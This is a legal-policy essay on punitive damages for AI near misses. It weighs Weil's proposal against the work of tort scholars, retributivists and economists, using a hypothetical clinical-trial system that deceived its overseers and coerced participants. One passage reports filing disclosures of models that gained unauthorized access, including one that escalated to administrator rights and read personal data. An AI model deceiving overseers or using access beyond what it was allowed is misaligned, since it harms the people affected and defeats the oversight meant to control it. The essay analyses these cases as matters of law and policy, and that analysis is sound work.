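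Courts have seen smaller versions of the problem. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) begins with *State Farm v. Campbell*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2003. The Campbells had sued their car insurer for refusing in bad faith to settle a claim arising from an accident, and their lawyer asked the jury to hold the company to account for what it was doing "across the country". They were awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the award because of the company's nationwide fraud, but the US Supreme Court struck down the punitive damages as excessive. By the Utah court's account, State Farm's other customers had at least lost something.

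Thomas Colby, another law professor, argued in the same year that punitive damages may punish only the wrong done to the plaintiff. He thinks they began as punishment for private wrongs, and that a court using them to punish a wrong to the public is in effect imposing criminal punishment without safeguards such as proof beyond reasonable doubt and the ban on trying someone twice. The Supreme Court had a related worry in *State Farm*, that several plaintiffs could each ask a jury to punish the same conduct, because a judgment for one doesn't bind the others.

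If Colby is right, the jury in the clinical trial case may punish the developer because its system deceived and coerced the participants. The danger to everyone else is relevant at most as evidence of how carelessly the developer treated the participants. The award might still be substantial, but the jury could not use 0.2% of $1 trillion to calculate it.

Sharkey reads *State Farm* more narrowly. She thinks the Court mainly wanted to stop one state from punishing conduct in others, and that it might let a jury count widespread harm within its own state. This would not help Weil much. A Californian jury could count only the danger to Californians, who make up about 39 million of the eight billion people at risk. If the risk is spread evenly, their share of the $2 billion is just under $10 million.

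### Paying people to sue

Defenders of punitive damages answer the windfall objection by pointing out that someone has to bring the case, and that people who have lost little won't bother unless they stand to gain. Mattison (2026), in *Punitive damages aren't a windfall*, notes that victims of consumer fraud often lose only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars each. He represents consumers in New Mexico and wrote to oppose limits on awards that his clients collect, but the problem he describes is real.

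The argument that plaintiffs need an incentive to sue applies to some near misses better than others. If an AI system scams thousands of people out of $200 each while gathering resources for something worse, the losses might be too small for anyone to sue. The trial participants have $100,000 each at stake, and $10 million together, which should be enough to attract a good lawyer. Proving the risk of catastrophe would cost them more, because they would have to hire experts to estimate it. A reward of a few million dollars, plus costs, would probably cover that, so the need for an incentive cannot justify the rest of the $2 billion.

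Giving 100 people control of the claim also lets them settle it, a problem that a smaller reward wouldn't solve. Suppose the developer offers them $50 million to stay silent about how the system deceived its overseers. Each participant would get $500,000, or five times the loss, without a trial. Some would reasonably accept. The other people at risk would then receive no money and might never learn what had happened, even though the claim was mostly about them.

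### Sending part of the award to a fund

Weil has suggested that part of the award could go to an AI safety fund. Deterrence theorists have no reason to object. Russell Gold's *Compensation's Role in Deterrence* reports that economists have argued that deterrence depends on how much a defendant must pay and how likely it is to pay, regardless of who gets the money. A fund would also help the people the developer endangered, because research that makes AI systems safer protects the patient at the hospital next door as well as the trial participants.

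Some American states have tried this with other punitive awards. When Sharkey wrote in 2003, eight states had split-recovery statutes, which send a percentage of punitive damages to a fund that the state or a court administers. She takes Iowa's as a model. In Iowa, a claimant may keep the whole award if the defendant aimed its conduct at that claimant. Otherwise the claimant keeps at most a quarter after costs, and the rest goes to a trust fund. The developer did not aim its conduct at the participants, so the second rule would apply. They could still keep up to $500 million between them, or $5 million each, 50 times what they lost. A legislature that wanted to remove the windfall would have to set a much lower share or a fixed reward.

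Claimants have more reason to settle when the fund takes more of their award. If both sides expect a verdict of $2.01 billion and the fund would take $1.5 billion of it, the claimants expect to receive $510 million. Any settlement between $510 million and $2.01 billion would leave both sides better off, and the fund would get nothing unless the statute also covered settlements. Sharkey lists collusive settlements among the difficulties with her own scheme, along with constitutional challenges. A claimant can argue that the state has taken property, and a defendant can argue that the state's share is really a fine.

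Encarnacion (2022) treats only the deterrent part of a punitive award as a windfall, which the state may divert. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* opens with Mohammed Saeed, a hotel employee whom a guest held at gunpoint, mocked as a "servant" and ordered to kneel and kiss his feet. Money that punishes the guest for this can properly go to Saeed. The trial participants have a milder complaint of the same kind, because the system deceived and coerced them, though its developer didn't intend this. A jury could award them something for it. Weil's $2 billion includes nothing for this, because the amount would be the same if the system had made them ill by an honest mistake that revealed the same risk. By Encarnacion's test, all of it can go to the fund.

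A safety fund therefore resolves most of the complaint about who keeps the money. It doesn't resolve Weinrib's and Coleman's objections, because the participants would still be suing over a danger to others, and the developer would still be paying for a loss that nobody suffered.

### Compensating society

Sharkey tries to meet that objection too. She argues that punitive damages already include some hidden compensation for people the defendant harmed who are not in court, and she would make it explicit. The jury would award ordinary damages to the plaintiff and a separate sum, "societal damages", for the others. Those who can be identified could collect from a fund, and where the harm is too diffuse for that, a specialized fund could spend the money on their behalf. This is still corrective justice of a sort, since the wrongdoer repairs harm it did to real people.

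Her scheme fits *State Farm*, where other policyholders had lost money, but not the clinical trial. She justifies societal damages by "real and identifiable" losses, and the catastrophe caused none because it never happened. The near miss might have caused some smaller losses. Other hospitals may have had to stop and audit trials that used the same system, and a regulator may have spent money on an investigation. Societal damages could cover those costs, but they would total far less than $2 billion.

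By 2021 Sharkey was relying more openly on deterrence. Her chapter *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* recommends putting the extra money a court must charge to deter harm into funds, which legislatures, courts or settling parties could set up. Weil's award fits this version better. But a court that adopts it can no longer justify the award as compensation to society, and has to show that the money prevents enough harm.

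More recently the International Center for Law & Economics, in *'Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,' by Catherine M. Sharkey*, summarized her 2003 argument as separating two functions that courts have combined under one name. "Societal damages" compensate for wider losses, while "anti-social penalties" punish. The $2 billion can't be compensation, so in Sharkey's terms it must be a penalty. That is awkward for Weil, who wants the award to be available without fault.

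### Claiming for the public

Dan Markel's *Retributive Damages* (2009) treats punitive damages as a penalty that does not belong to the victim. Markel, a retributivist, argues that they should serve the public's interest in seeing wrongdoers get what they deserve. The claimant sues on the public's behalf and receives a modest reward and legal costs, and the rest goes to the state. The objection that a participant is claiming for a wrong to other people is much weaker under this scheme, because the claimant is meant to act for others.

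Markel's scheme supports Weil's proposal less than it first appears to. He would punish only defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly, and he would set the amount by how blameworthy they were. A merely negligent developer would pay no retributive damages. A reckless one might pay a great deal, but the court would not calculate the amount by multiplying 0.2% by $1 trillion. Markel also has to meet Colby's demand for safeguards. He would give defendants more procedural protection than they now have in civil cases but less than in criminal ones, and Colby might well think this too little for a court that punishes a wrong to the public.

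It also becomes unclear why the public's representative has to be someone the system made ill, since a state attorney general could bring the case instead. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It awarded a 20-year-old woman $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (Fortune, 2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection laws (James Madison Institute, 2026). The state won more than 60 times the Los Angeles total without any individual receiving a fortune.

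In August, 47 states settled with Meta for $17.1 billion. Meta also agreed to limit how long teenagers can stay logged in to Facebook and Instagram (Mystal 2026, *The Lesson of META's Defeat*). A similar settlement could require an AI developer to change how it tests its systems, which may protect the people at risk better than money would.

The comparison is limited because the states were suing over harm that they said Meta's products had already done to children. To sue over a near miss, an attorney general would need a statute that makes the dangerous conduct itself a violation. Public enforcement also depends on officials who have the time and the will to act. Mattison says federal agencies have effectively stopped enforcing consumer protection law. He has an interest in saying so, but an administration that doesn't want to restrain AI companies could easily leave such a statute unused.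 One attraction of private suits is that no official can drop them. A legislature could keep some of that protection by letting injured people sue for a fixed reward when the authorities do nothing.

Money collected from AI developers would not automatically go to AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists notes that most federal settlement money goes to the Treasury and that federal enforcers have little power to direct it elsewhere. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is an exception because it may pay civil penalties into a fund for consumer education. Congress would have to create a similar fund for AI.

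With those rules in place, a suit by a public authority avoids both the windfall and the objection that tort claims belong to particular victims. Weinrib, Coleman, Goldberg and Zipursky are writing about private law, and none of their arguments rules out state penalties for dangerous conduct. The authority would still have to explain why $2 billion is the right charge when the catastrophe never happened.

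## Weighing the deterrence case for punishing the risk

Defenders of the $2 billion charge can answer that the risk was the only thing the developer controlled. It chose to deploy a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and whether the catastrophe then happened was a matter of luck. A penalty can only influence the choice, so a legislature that wants fewer catastrophes should penalize developers for taking the risk. Police stop drunk drivers for the same reason, without waiting for them to hit someone.

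The deterrence argument works even if nobody lost anything and the 100 trial participants have no claim to the money. Weil told AXRP that the aim is to make developers as cautious as they would be if they owned the world.

### Charging for the act or for the harm

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell works out when a penalty should wait for harm. He separates act-based sanctions, which follow dangerous conduct, from harm-based sanctions, which follow only if the conduct hurts someone. A city uses an act-based sanction when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers, whether or not there is a fire, and a court uses a harm-based one when it makes the hotel pay guests hurt in a fire.

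In his example, a person can gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the person pays only when the harm happens, the penalty has to reach 500 to cancel the gain, because 10% of 500 is 50. Someone with less than 500 will go ahead. If the law charges 100 every time someone commits the act, it can deter anyone who owns at least 50. The less likely the harm, the more an act-based sanction helps deter people who could not pay for it.

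Shavell also gives reasons to wait for harm. An authority that penalizes a dangerous act has to know how likely harm was, even when no injury occurred. If the state has no idea how often people step on an exposed live wire, it does better to penalize the injuries. Waiting also costs less, because most dangerous acts cause no harm and so never reach a court.

Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, applied the same analysis to failures. He counted any potentially harmful activity as an attempt, even if no criminal code would. Punishing attempts makes a penalty more likely and takes little extra police work, because police looking for people who did harm will come across failed attempts anyway. If the court knows how dangerous the act was, the penalty can be as high as for an act that caused the harm. If it does not, failure may be some evidence that the act was less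 dangerous. For example, when a poisoner's victim survives, the dose may have been too low.

For the developer in the clinical trial, this means no reduction in punishment merely because the catastrophe did not happen. The lack of a catastrophe is hardly evidence of safety, since a system with a 0.2% risk would cause no catastrophe 99.8% of the time.

Shavell does not conclude that tort courts should punish near misses. In a companion study, *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), he points out that people who cause accidents usually face a suit, so having to pay for the injuries they cause is normally enough incentive to be careful. But he assumes that they can pay, and the developer could not after a large enough catastrophe.

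*Punishing Attempts* sets out an argument that punishing failed crimes deters nobody, because people who attempt a crime expect to succeed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that some people fear punishment only if they fail. Treason was his clearest case, since successful rebels take over the courts. Although an AI developer does not want its system to cause a catastrophe, it is in a similar position, because the law can punish it after a near miss but not after the worst outcome.

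### What a company worth $100 billion expects to pay

Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. With a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is at most 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for everyone else, but the developer would be spending $1 billion to save at most $200 million.

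The same is true for any harm larger than a company's value. Regulation is the obvious remedy, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Weil's remedy is the near-miss award, and its size depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose that one in ten deployments as risky as this one injures people who sue, and that almost all the others end without incident. For the developer to expect to pay $2 billion, a court has to award ten times as much in the one case it sees:

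$2,000,000,000 ÷ 0.1 = $20,000,000,000

Strictly, an award of $18 billion would be enough, because the developer already expects to lose $200 million through the catastrophe itself. Either award would make the $1 billion precaution worth buying for the developer.

This is ten times the award in Weil's clinical-trial example. Weil gives a formula for each claimant's share of the punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

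S = N × CP/CT × EP/EA

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. CP is the claimant's own compensation, which totals $10 million for all 100 participants. EP/EA is how much precautions against this injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, relative to the average for all the injuries the system might cause. If this injury is average, the ratio is 1.

The answer depends on CT, which Weil defines as the compensable harm that the developer's actions could be expected to cause. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $1 million, so the participants together receive $2 billion × 10, or $20 billion. But when Weil explains how to estimate CT, he says that the system will presumably be off the market by the time of the trial, so a court only has to work out how much harm it has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and reduce the award to $2 billion. The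 developer would then expect to pay only $200 million for near misses, and it would still refuse the $1 billion precaution. Courts would therefore have to use Weil's definition rather than his shortcut to get the deterrence he wants. The $2 billion in the clinical-trial example is the right deterrent only if the system was certain to injure someone.

The choice also affects how a developer can reduce what it owes. Under the shortcut, halving the chance of a near miss halves the developer's expected payment, whereas under the definition, making near misses rarer saves it nothing if the catastrophic risk stays the same. Weil has conceded in an online comment that developers might work to eliminate near misses without doing much about the larger danger, and he relies on EP/EA to prevent this.

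The formula cannot stop a developer from choosing not to investigate its system's risks. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find can become evidence for punitive damages. A developer that faces $20 billion in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation has far more reason not to investigate.

### Where the award stops working

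A court can't collect more than the developer owns, even after a near miss. If only one risky deployment in 50 led to a near miss, the award would have to be $100 billion, everything the company owns. If near misses were rarer still, no award the company could pay would restore the incentive.

Weil states this limit himself. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, they would probably do too little about the most extreme risks. A 10% chance of a near miss and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe give 50 near misses per catastrophe. If the limit is based on what the company can pay rather than what it can insure, punitive damages can then address harms up to $5 trillion, which is enough for the clinical-trial example.

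A penalty for near misses is nowhere near enough to deter a risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion lives come to $80,000 trillion. If a developer can lose at most $100 billion and faces a near miss one time in ten, it can expect to pay at most $10 billion for near misses. That equals the expected harm from a 1 in 8 million risk of extinction. A developer that took a 1 in 500 risk would expect to pay no more than one that took a 1 in 8 million risk. Shavell thinks an injunction may work better than a penalty when a company could cause great harm but owns little.

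The ceiling also weakens Weil's claim that rough estimates are good enough if juries don't err systematically in one direction. Suppose nine juries in ten put the risk at zero and the tenth puts it at 2%. Their average matches the true risk of 0.2%, so they are unbiased. But the tenth jury would award $200 billion, and the company can pay only $100 billion. The average payment after a near miss is then $10 billion, half of what it should be.

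### Paying for the developers who escape

Of the $20 billion, only $2 billion corresponds to the risk this developer took. The other $18 billion makes up for the nine in ten equally risky developers who pay nothing. Economists see no problem with this, since every developer faced the same odds when it deployed its system. A retributivist will reply that what the developer deserves depends on what it did. Even if the police caught only one litterer in a thousand, a $50,000 fine for dropping a wrapper would be unjust, because the low odds of being caught don't make littering any worse.

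Another objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a court may never punish someone merely as a means to some other good, even the safety of everyone else. If the court chose $20 billion because of its effect on other companies, it seems to be using the developer in this way. Ramakrishnan similarly thinks it may be wrong to make an injured person with a good claim bear extra legal costs for the greater good.

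Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) offers a way to keep deterrence and still limit punishment. Hart thought that people argue past each other because they treat several questions as one. Reducing harm may justify having a system of punishment, but it doesn't follow that a court may punish anyone it would be useful to punish, or as severely as would be useful. He thought that fairness should normally limit punishment to people who broke the law and had a fair chance to obey it, and that penalties should roughly follow the seriousness of offences and be similar for similar offenders.

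Hart's distinction answers the complaint that a court aiming at deterrence must treat the developer as a mere tool. If the developer broke a rule that it could have followed, the court can punish it under a system whose purpose is to prevent harm. But Hart's limit on severity makes the $20 billion award harder to defend, because nine-tenths of it has nothing to do with the seriousness of what this developer did. Hart allowed that many people might think it right to override these limits in an extreme case, provided they saw that they were sacrificing an important principle. A serious risk of extinction could be such a case, but it is also where the award works worst.

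A legislature that accepted Hart's limits could charge $2 billion for every such deployment, whether or not anyone was hurt. Each of the ten developers would then pay for its own risk. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski find that act-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well in a simple model where offenders care only about the average cost, though act-based sanctions punish more people. A moralist may see that as an advantage, since all ten developers took the risk. In practice, though, an authority would have to find the nine deployments that hurt no one, without an injury to alert it to them.

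### Whether the developer is paying a price

Defenders can try to avoid questions of desert by denying that the award is a punishment. In a 1984 article, the legal economist Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a detriment for doing something forbidden. A parking meter fee is a price, while a ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction. Nobody asks whether a driver deserves to pay the meter or thinks the city is using the driver merely as a means.

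If Weil's award is a price, the moral objections lose much of their force. But a court that called the $2 billion a price would be telling the public that a company may impose a 0.2% risk of catastrophe on everyone if it can afford to. Many supporters of the award want the court to say the opposite. The $20 billion version is also a strange price, like a parking meter that charges nine drivers nothing and the tenth driver ten times the normal rate.

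Cooter advised lawmakers to use prices when officials can estimate the harm that conduct causes but don't know what people ought to do about it. He recommended sanctions when officials know how people ought to behave but can only guess at the harm when they don't. Weil often says that governments don't know which precautions would make AI safe, which is a reason to prefer a price. But the price has to be accurate, because a developer charged for half the expected harm has only half the incentive to prevent it, and the 0.2% estimate is the least reliable number in the calculation.

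A sanction can be much less accurate, since it only has to cost more than the developer would gain by breaking the rule. If a $50 million outside test would have halved the risk, a court does not need a precise estimate of the catastrophe's harm to set a penalty that makes skipping the test unprofitable. Shavell's analysis supports this. A sanction larger than the harm does not discourage desirable conduct if the law penalizes only undesirable conduct, but an excessive one also discourages useful projects if developers must pay regardless of fault.

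### Two critics who also want less risk

Cristian Trout shares Weil's aim but thinks the award would do little to make developers careful. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) writes that it sends "a very oblique and noisy signal". A developer would learn years later, from a jury, which injuries counted as signs of a greater danger and how much they cost. Trout suspects that some companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. He also doubts that courts will always find injuries that are related to the catastrophic risk, and expects their estimates to be improvised and vary widely.

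He would make developers pay in advance. Under his scheme, the government insures the catastrophic risk, and every developer above a certain computing threshold pays a fee for each large training run. Officials set the fee by regularly asking experts, including the developers, how likely particular disasters are. To encourage honesty, they reward answers that are more common than the group predicted. They can ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The fees help pay for safety research, and the largest public contributions go to projects that many developers support.

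In Cooter's terms, Trout's fee is a price. Every developer pays it, so none has to pay for the nine who escape, and none has to deserve the charge. Shavell's main reason to wait for harm was that it reveals how dangerous the conduct was, but Weil gives up most of this advantage by asking only how the risk looked at deployment. Experts could answer the same question earlier in a survey, though a lawsuit may still uncover internal documents that a survey would not.

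The fee may be crude, though. Trout complains that American nuclear operators paid fees based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to take any precaution other than limiting size. He recommends a fee based on the computing power used in training, which will have the same fault unless officials also adjust it for each developer's precautions. He admits that his methods need more testing. By the time he wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he was working for a company in the AI insurance business. The paper favors requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialized insurer.

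Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to liability without fault because negligence still gives a company that faces ruin a reason to be careful, as in his example of the $1 trillion and $5 trillion disasters. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that careful testing may save the business.

In his second, more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety regimes, and the catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table adds the cost of each regime to what the developer would expect to pay afterwards, capping every payment at $5 billion. The last column adds a near-miss award, assuming that one deployment in ten leads to a near miss under every regime.

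| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total, strict liability | Total, negligence, if the advanced regime counts as careful | Total, strict liability plus near-miss awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $560 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $575 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $405 million |

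Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, that regime becomes the cheapest choice under negligence, as Ramakrishnan expects. His figures don't support his further claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. Even if the court accepted nothing less, the developer would be spending an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, though avoiding damage to its reputation might make up some of the difference.

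The near-miss award makes the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, also the cheapest for the developer. Weil's proposal does better than ordinary negligence here, but the improvement doesn't depend on strict liability. If a court awarded near-miss damages only against careless developers, and treated only the comprehensive regime as careful, this developer would still pay $200 million for that regime rather than expect to lose $560 million without it.

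## Establishing that the developer was at fault

A legislature could require proof of fault and still keep much of the deterrence that near-miss awards provide. Weil would not require it, and retributivists object most strongly to this part of his proposal.

### Punishment without fault

Retributivists need not object to compensation without fault. When a careful blasting company breaks windows, someone has to pay for the glass, and it seems fairer to charge the company than the owners. But the catastrophe did not happen, so if the developer keeps the $2 billion, no one else is left with a loss. To take the money as punishment, a court has to think that the developer deserves to lose it, and the developer deserves that only if it did something wrong.

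Ordinary negligence is a harder case because the developer fell short of reasonable care, but perhaps without noticing. Some retributivists think people deserve punishment only for what they knowingly choose, and an engineer who overlooks a warning in a log has not chosen to endanger anyone. Hart, by contrast, thought it could be fair to punish a careless person who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. Even so, a moment's inattention is a small wrong, and it is hard to see how it could deserve a penalty 200 times the compensation.

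Deterrence theorists reply that the developer's state of mind is irrelevant, because compensation deters too little either way. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they do not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

His more interesting argument concerns precautions that nobody has invented yet. Nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and a court applying a negligence standard would require only well-established precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million on research with a one-in-five chance of finding a way to halve the 0.2% risk. Halving the risk is worth $1 billion, so the research is worth $200 million. No court would call the developer careless for not making a discovery, but a developer that expected to pay for the whole risk would have a reason to fund the research.

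A retributivist can accept all of this and still deny that the developer deserves punishment. If officials adjusted a fee like Trout's for each developer's risk, it would give a blameless developer the same reason to fund the research, and courts could reserve punitive damages for developers who were at fault.

### The Model Penal Code's test

The most influential American definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation, given the purpose of his conduct and the circumstances he knows about. Someone who should have noticed such a risk but didn't is only negligent. The Code is about crimes, but American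 courts use similar language when they decide whether to allow punitive damages.

Recklessness under the Code relates to a particular harm. The developer in the clinical trial knew that the system had lied in earlier tests, so it might have been reckless about the participants' health without ever having thought about a catastrophe. That would justify punishing it for what it did to the participants. To justify the $2 billion, the claimants have to prove that it consciously disregarded the risk of the catastrophe.

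### What the developer knew

A jury can find the developer at fault if the people who deployed the system knew there was a real chance of disaster and went ahead, even if they didn't expect it. Weil himself says they probably thought the system was less misaligned than it was, or they would not have deployed it.

Claimants have looked for evidence of that knowledge in executives' public statements. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Courthouse News reported that plaintiffs in an early suit against OpenAI used the remark as evidence that the company disregarded the danger. Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future would go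 "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

These remarks are about AI as a whole. Amodei could believe there is a 25% chance of a bad future and still think that a particular release adds almost nothing to that risk. His remark would defeat a claim that nobody at the company had thought about catastrophe, but a jury would need evidence about the system the company released to find conscious disregard.

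Anthropic's securities filings come closer to establishing fault. The company publicly registered its share offering on 26 October 2026 and warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Four nonprofit groups that sued five developers on 12 November cite this warning from the amended filing of 10 November (Athrappully, 2026). The warning gives no probability, so it doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe was, but it does show that the company knew other people would bear most of the loss. Someone who knows that and goes ahead seems more blameworthy than someone who never considered who would pay.

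梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the November amendment with the version filed eight days earlier. Anthropic had moved the risk that its models might act autonomously to the top of the list and added incidents that had already happened. During misconfigured outside security tests, four models gained unauthorized access to real systems. One, an early version that could not abandon an impossible task, used a password it had found to get administrator rights, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that each model had worked alone, and that its investigation found no model pursuing goals outside its task or trying to avoid oversight.

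A company that had written this and then deployed the clinical-trial system could not claim it had never imagined a model exceeding its authority. It could still say it had not known of a model deceiving its overseers, which is the more alarming part of the clinical-trial case.

A developer can go ahead after a warning without disregarding it. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic released two variants of a new model the day before the November filing, and offered one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organizations. In a case about such a release, a jury would have to decide whether precautions like this were a serious response to the danger the company had described.

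### Whether candour should count against a developer

If courts treat executives' statements about risk as proof of recklessness, lawyers will tell executives to stop making them, and outsiders will learn less about the danger. A developer that measures its system's risk and records 0.2% could owe $2 billion, while a rival that never measures the risk might owe only the $10 million in compensation.

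This objection is stronger against the retributivists' rule than against Weil's. Under Weil's rule, the jury decides how large the developer should have thought the risk was, so ignorance alone doesn't help the developer. A frank internal report would still help the claimants prove how large the risk was.

Silence is also less of a danger when the law requires disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their risks, so investors could sue one that left out a known danger. These companies still have some freedom in how much they write. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, against 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still downplayed the danger a good deal (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

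Courts could limit how claimants use developers' candid statements. American federal courts do not let a claimant prove fault by showing that the defendant made repairs after an accident, partly because defendants might otherwise leave the hazard in place. A similar rule could exclude a developer's general warnings about AI but admit evidence of what the developer knew about the system it released.

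Being open about a risk can also count in a developer's favor if the people who hear the warning can act on it. A developer that reports a risk to a regulator with the power to block the release gives up some of its control over the danger, but reporting it only to investors leaves the people at risk no safer.

### A small chance of an enormous harm

The Code has no figure for a "substantial" risk. It makes sense to call a small risk substantial when the harm would be very large, although on a narrow reading 0.2% is too small. A man who points a revolver with 500 chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun is surely reckless, even though the stranger's risk is only 0.2%. If the catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the developer has in effect pointed that gun at 100,000 people.

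Judging whether a risk was substantial by expected harm alone can go too far. At $10 million a life, even a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 million and would count as substantial, though nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion risk from none at all. A court could avoid this by requiring specific evidence of danger, such as earlier tests in which the system had deceived its overseers, before it calculates expected harm. That would also protect a developer from a huge penalty based on one expert's hunch.

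### Benefits, and the rival who would do worse

Taking even a large risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. A surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if nothing else could save him. AI developers can also point to large benefits. Anthropic, for example, told investors to expect leaps in curing diseases. Weil replies that an activity's wider benefits do not entitle the people who profit from it to make others bear its risks, and that governments can pay for the benefits directly through grants and prizes.

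A jury would do better to compare the release with the same release after the precaution the developer skipped. Suppose a $50 million outside test would have halved a 0.2% risk, saving $1 billion in expected harm, and each month of delay would have cost patients $300 million. If the test took two months, its full cost would have been $650 million, so skipping it was unjustified. If it took four months, its full cost would have been $1.25 billion, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Anyone who thinks gains to patients cannot make up for danger to other people will consider skipping the test unjustified in both cases.

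Developers can also argue that if they held back, a less careful rival would take their place. Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Suppose the developer's system carries a 0.2% risk and the rival's a 0.5% risk. If the rival will release its system only when the developer stays out, the developer's release lowers the total risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the rival will release anyway, the developer's release raises the total from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

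A developer that excuses a risky release by pointing to a more dangerous rival has to show that the release would keep the rival out, which it can rarely know. Every company can say the same about its competitors, and they cannot all be the safest. Even a developer that is right about its rival has no excuse for skipping a precaution it could have taken without losing its place. Fear of losing business is a weaker excuse, because losing customers does not justify endangering strangers unless the customers would go to a more dangerous developer. Mowshowitz, for example, reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that its rivals would beat it if it did not use AI to improve its own models.

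A developer that sincerely feared its rivals would presumably want everyone to slow down together. Amodei called for this in September 2026. Later that month a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Weil thinks antitrust exemptions may be warranted. As long as companies can be sued for coordinating, a jury should not read much into a developer's failure to coordinate.

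### Disagreement among experts

Informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that when an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that he expected AI, like earlier advances, to bring people more prosperity, health and freedom.

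Sincere disagreement about the size of a risk can help a developer, because recklessness depends on what the developer actually believed. If it studied its system and concluded that the risk was close to zero, it did not consciously disregard a 0.2% risk and was at most negligent, even if a jury later thinks the conclusion was foolish.

A developer that knows experts disagree about whether its system could cause a catastrophe already knows something about the risk. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right that a catastrophe is impossible, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right that the risk is 2%. Its own estimate should then be 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2%. The estimate would be zero only if the developer were certain that the pessimists were wrong, and few developers could honestly claim to be certain.

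The developer can fairly answer that somebody always predicts disaster, and that jurors who have just seen its system fail will take the pessimists too seriously. Jurors should therefore give such predictions weight only if the pessimists had evidence about systems of this kind when the developer released this one.

### Three developers who took the same risk

Suppose three developers each released a system with a 0.2% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and each system later injured 100 people. The first developer had an internal report with the correct figure, ignored it and refused to pay for an outside test. The second tested its system, misread the results in good faith and thought the risk was close to zero. The third took every available precaution, knew a 0.2% risk remained and released the system because it thought the benefits justified the risk.

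| Theory | Knew and ignored the risk | Misjudged it in good faith | Took every precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective justice | Compensation | Compensation if it was careless | Compensation only under strict liability |
| Civil recourse | Compensation, and punitive damages for its treatment of the participants | Compensation if it was careless | Compensation only under strict liability |
| Retributivism, in Markel's version | Punitive damages that match its blame | No punishment | No punishment, unless the release was still reckless |
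| Deterrence within Hart's limits | A penalty in proportion to the offence | A smaller penalty if it could have judged better | No punishment if it broke no rule |
| Deterrence in Weil's version | $2 billion | $2 billion, or less if the evidence supported its mistake | $2 billion |

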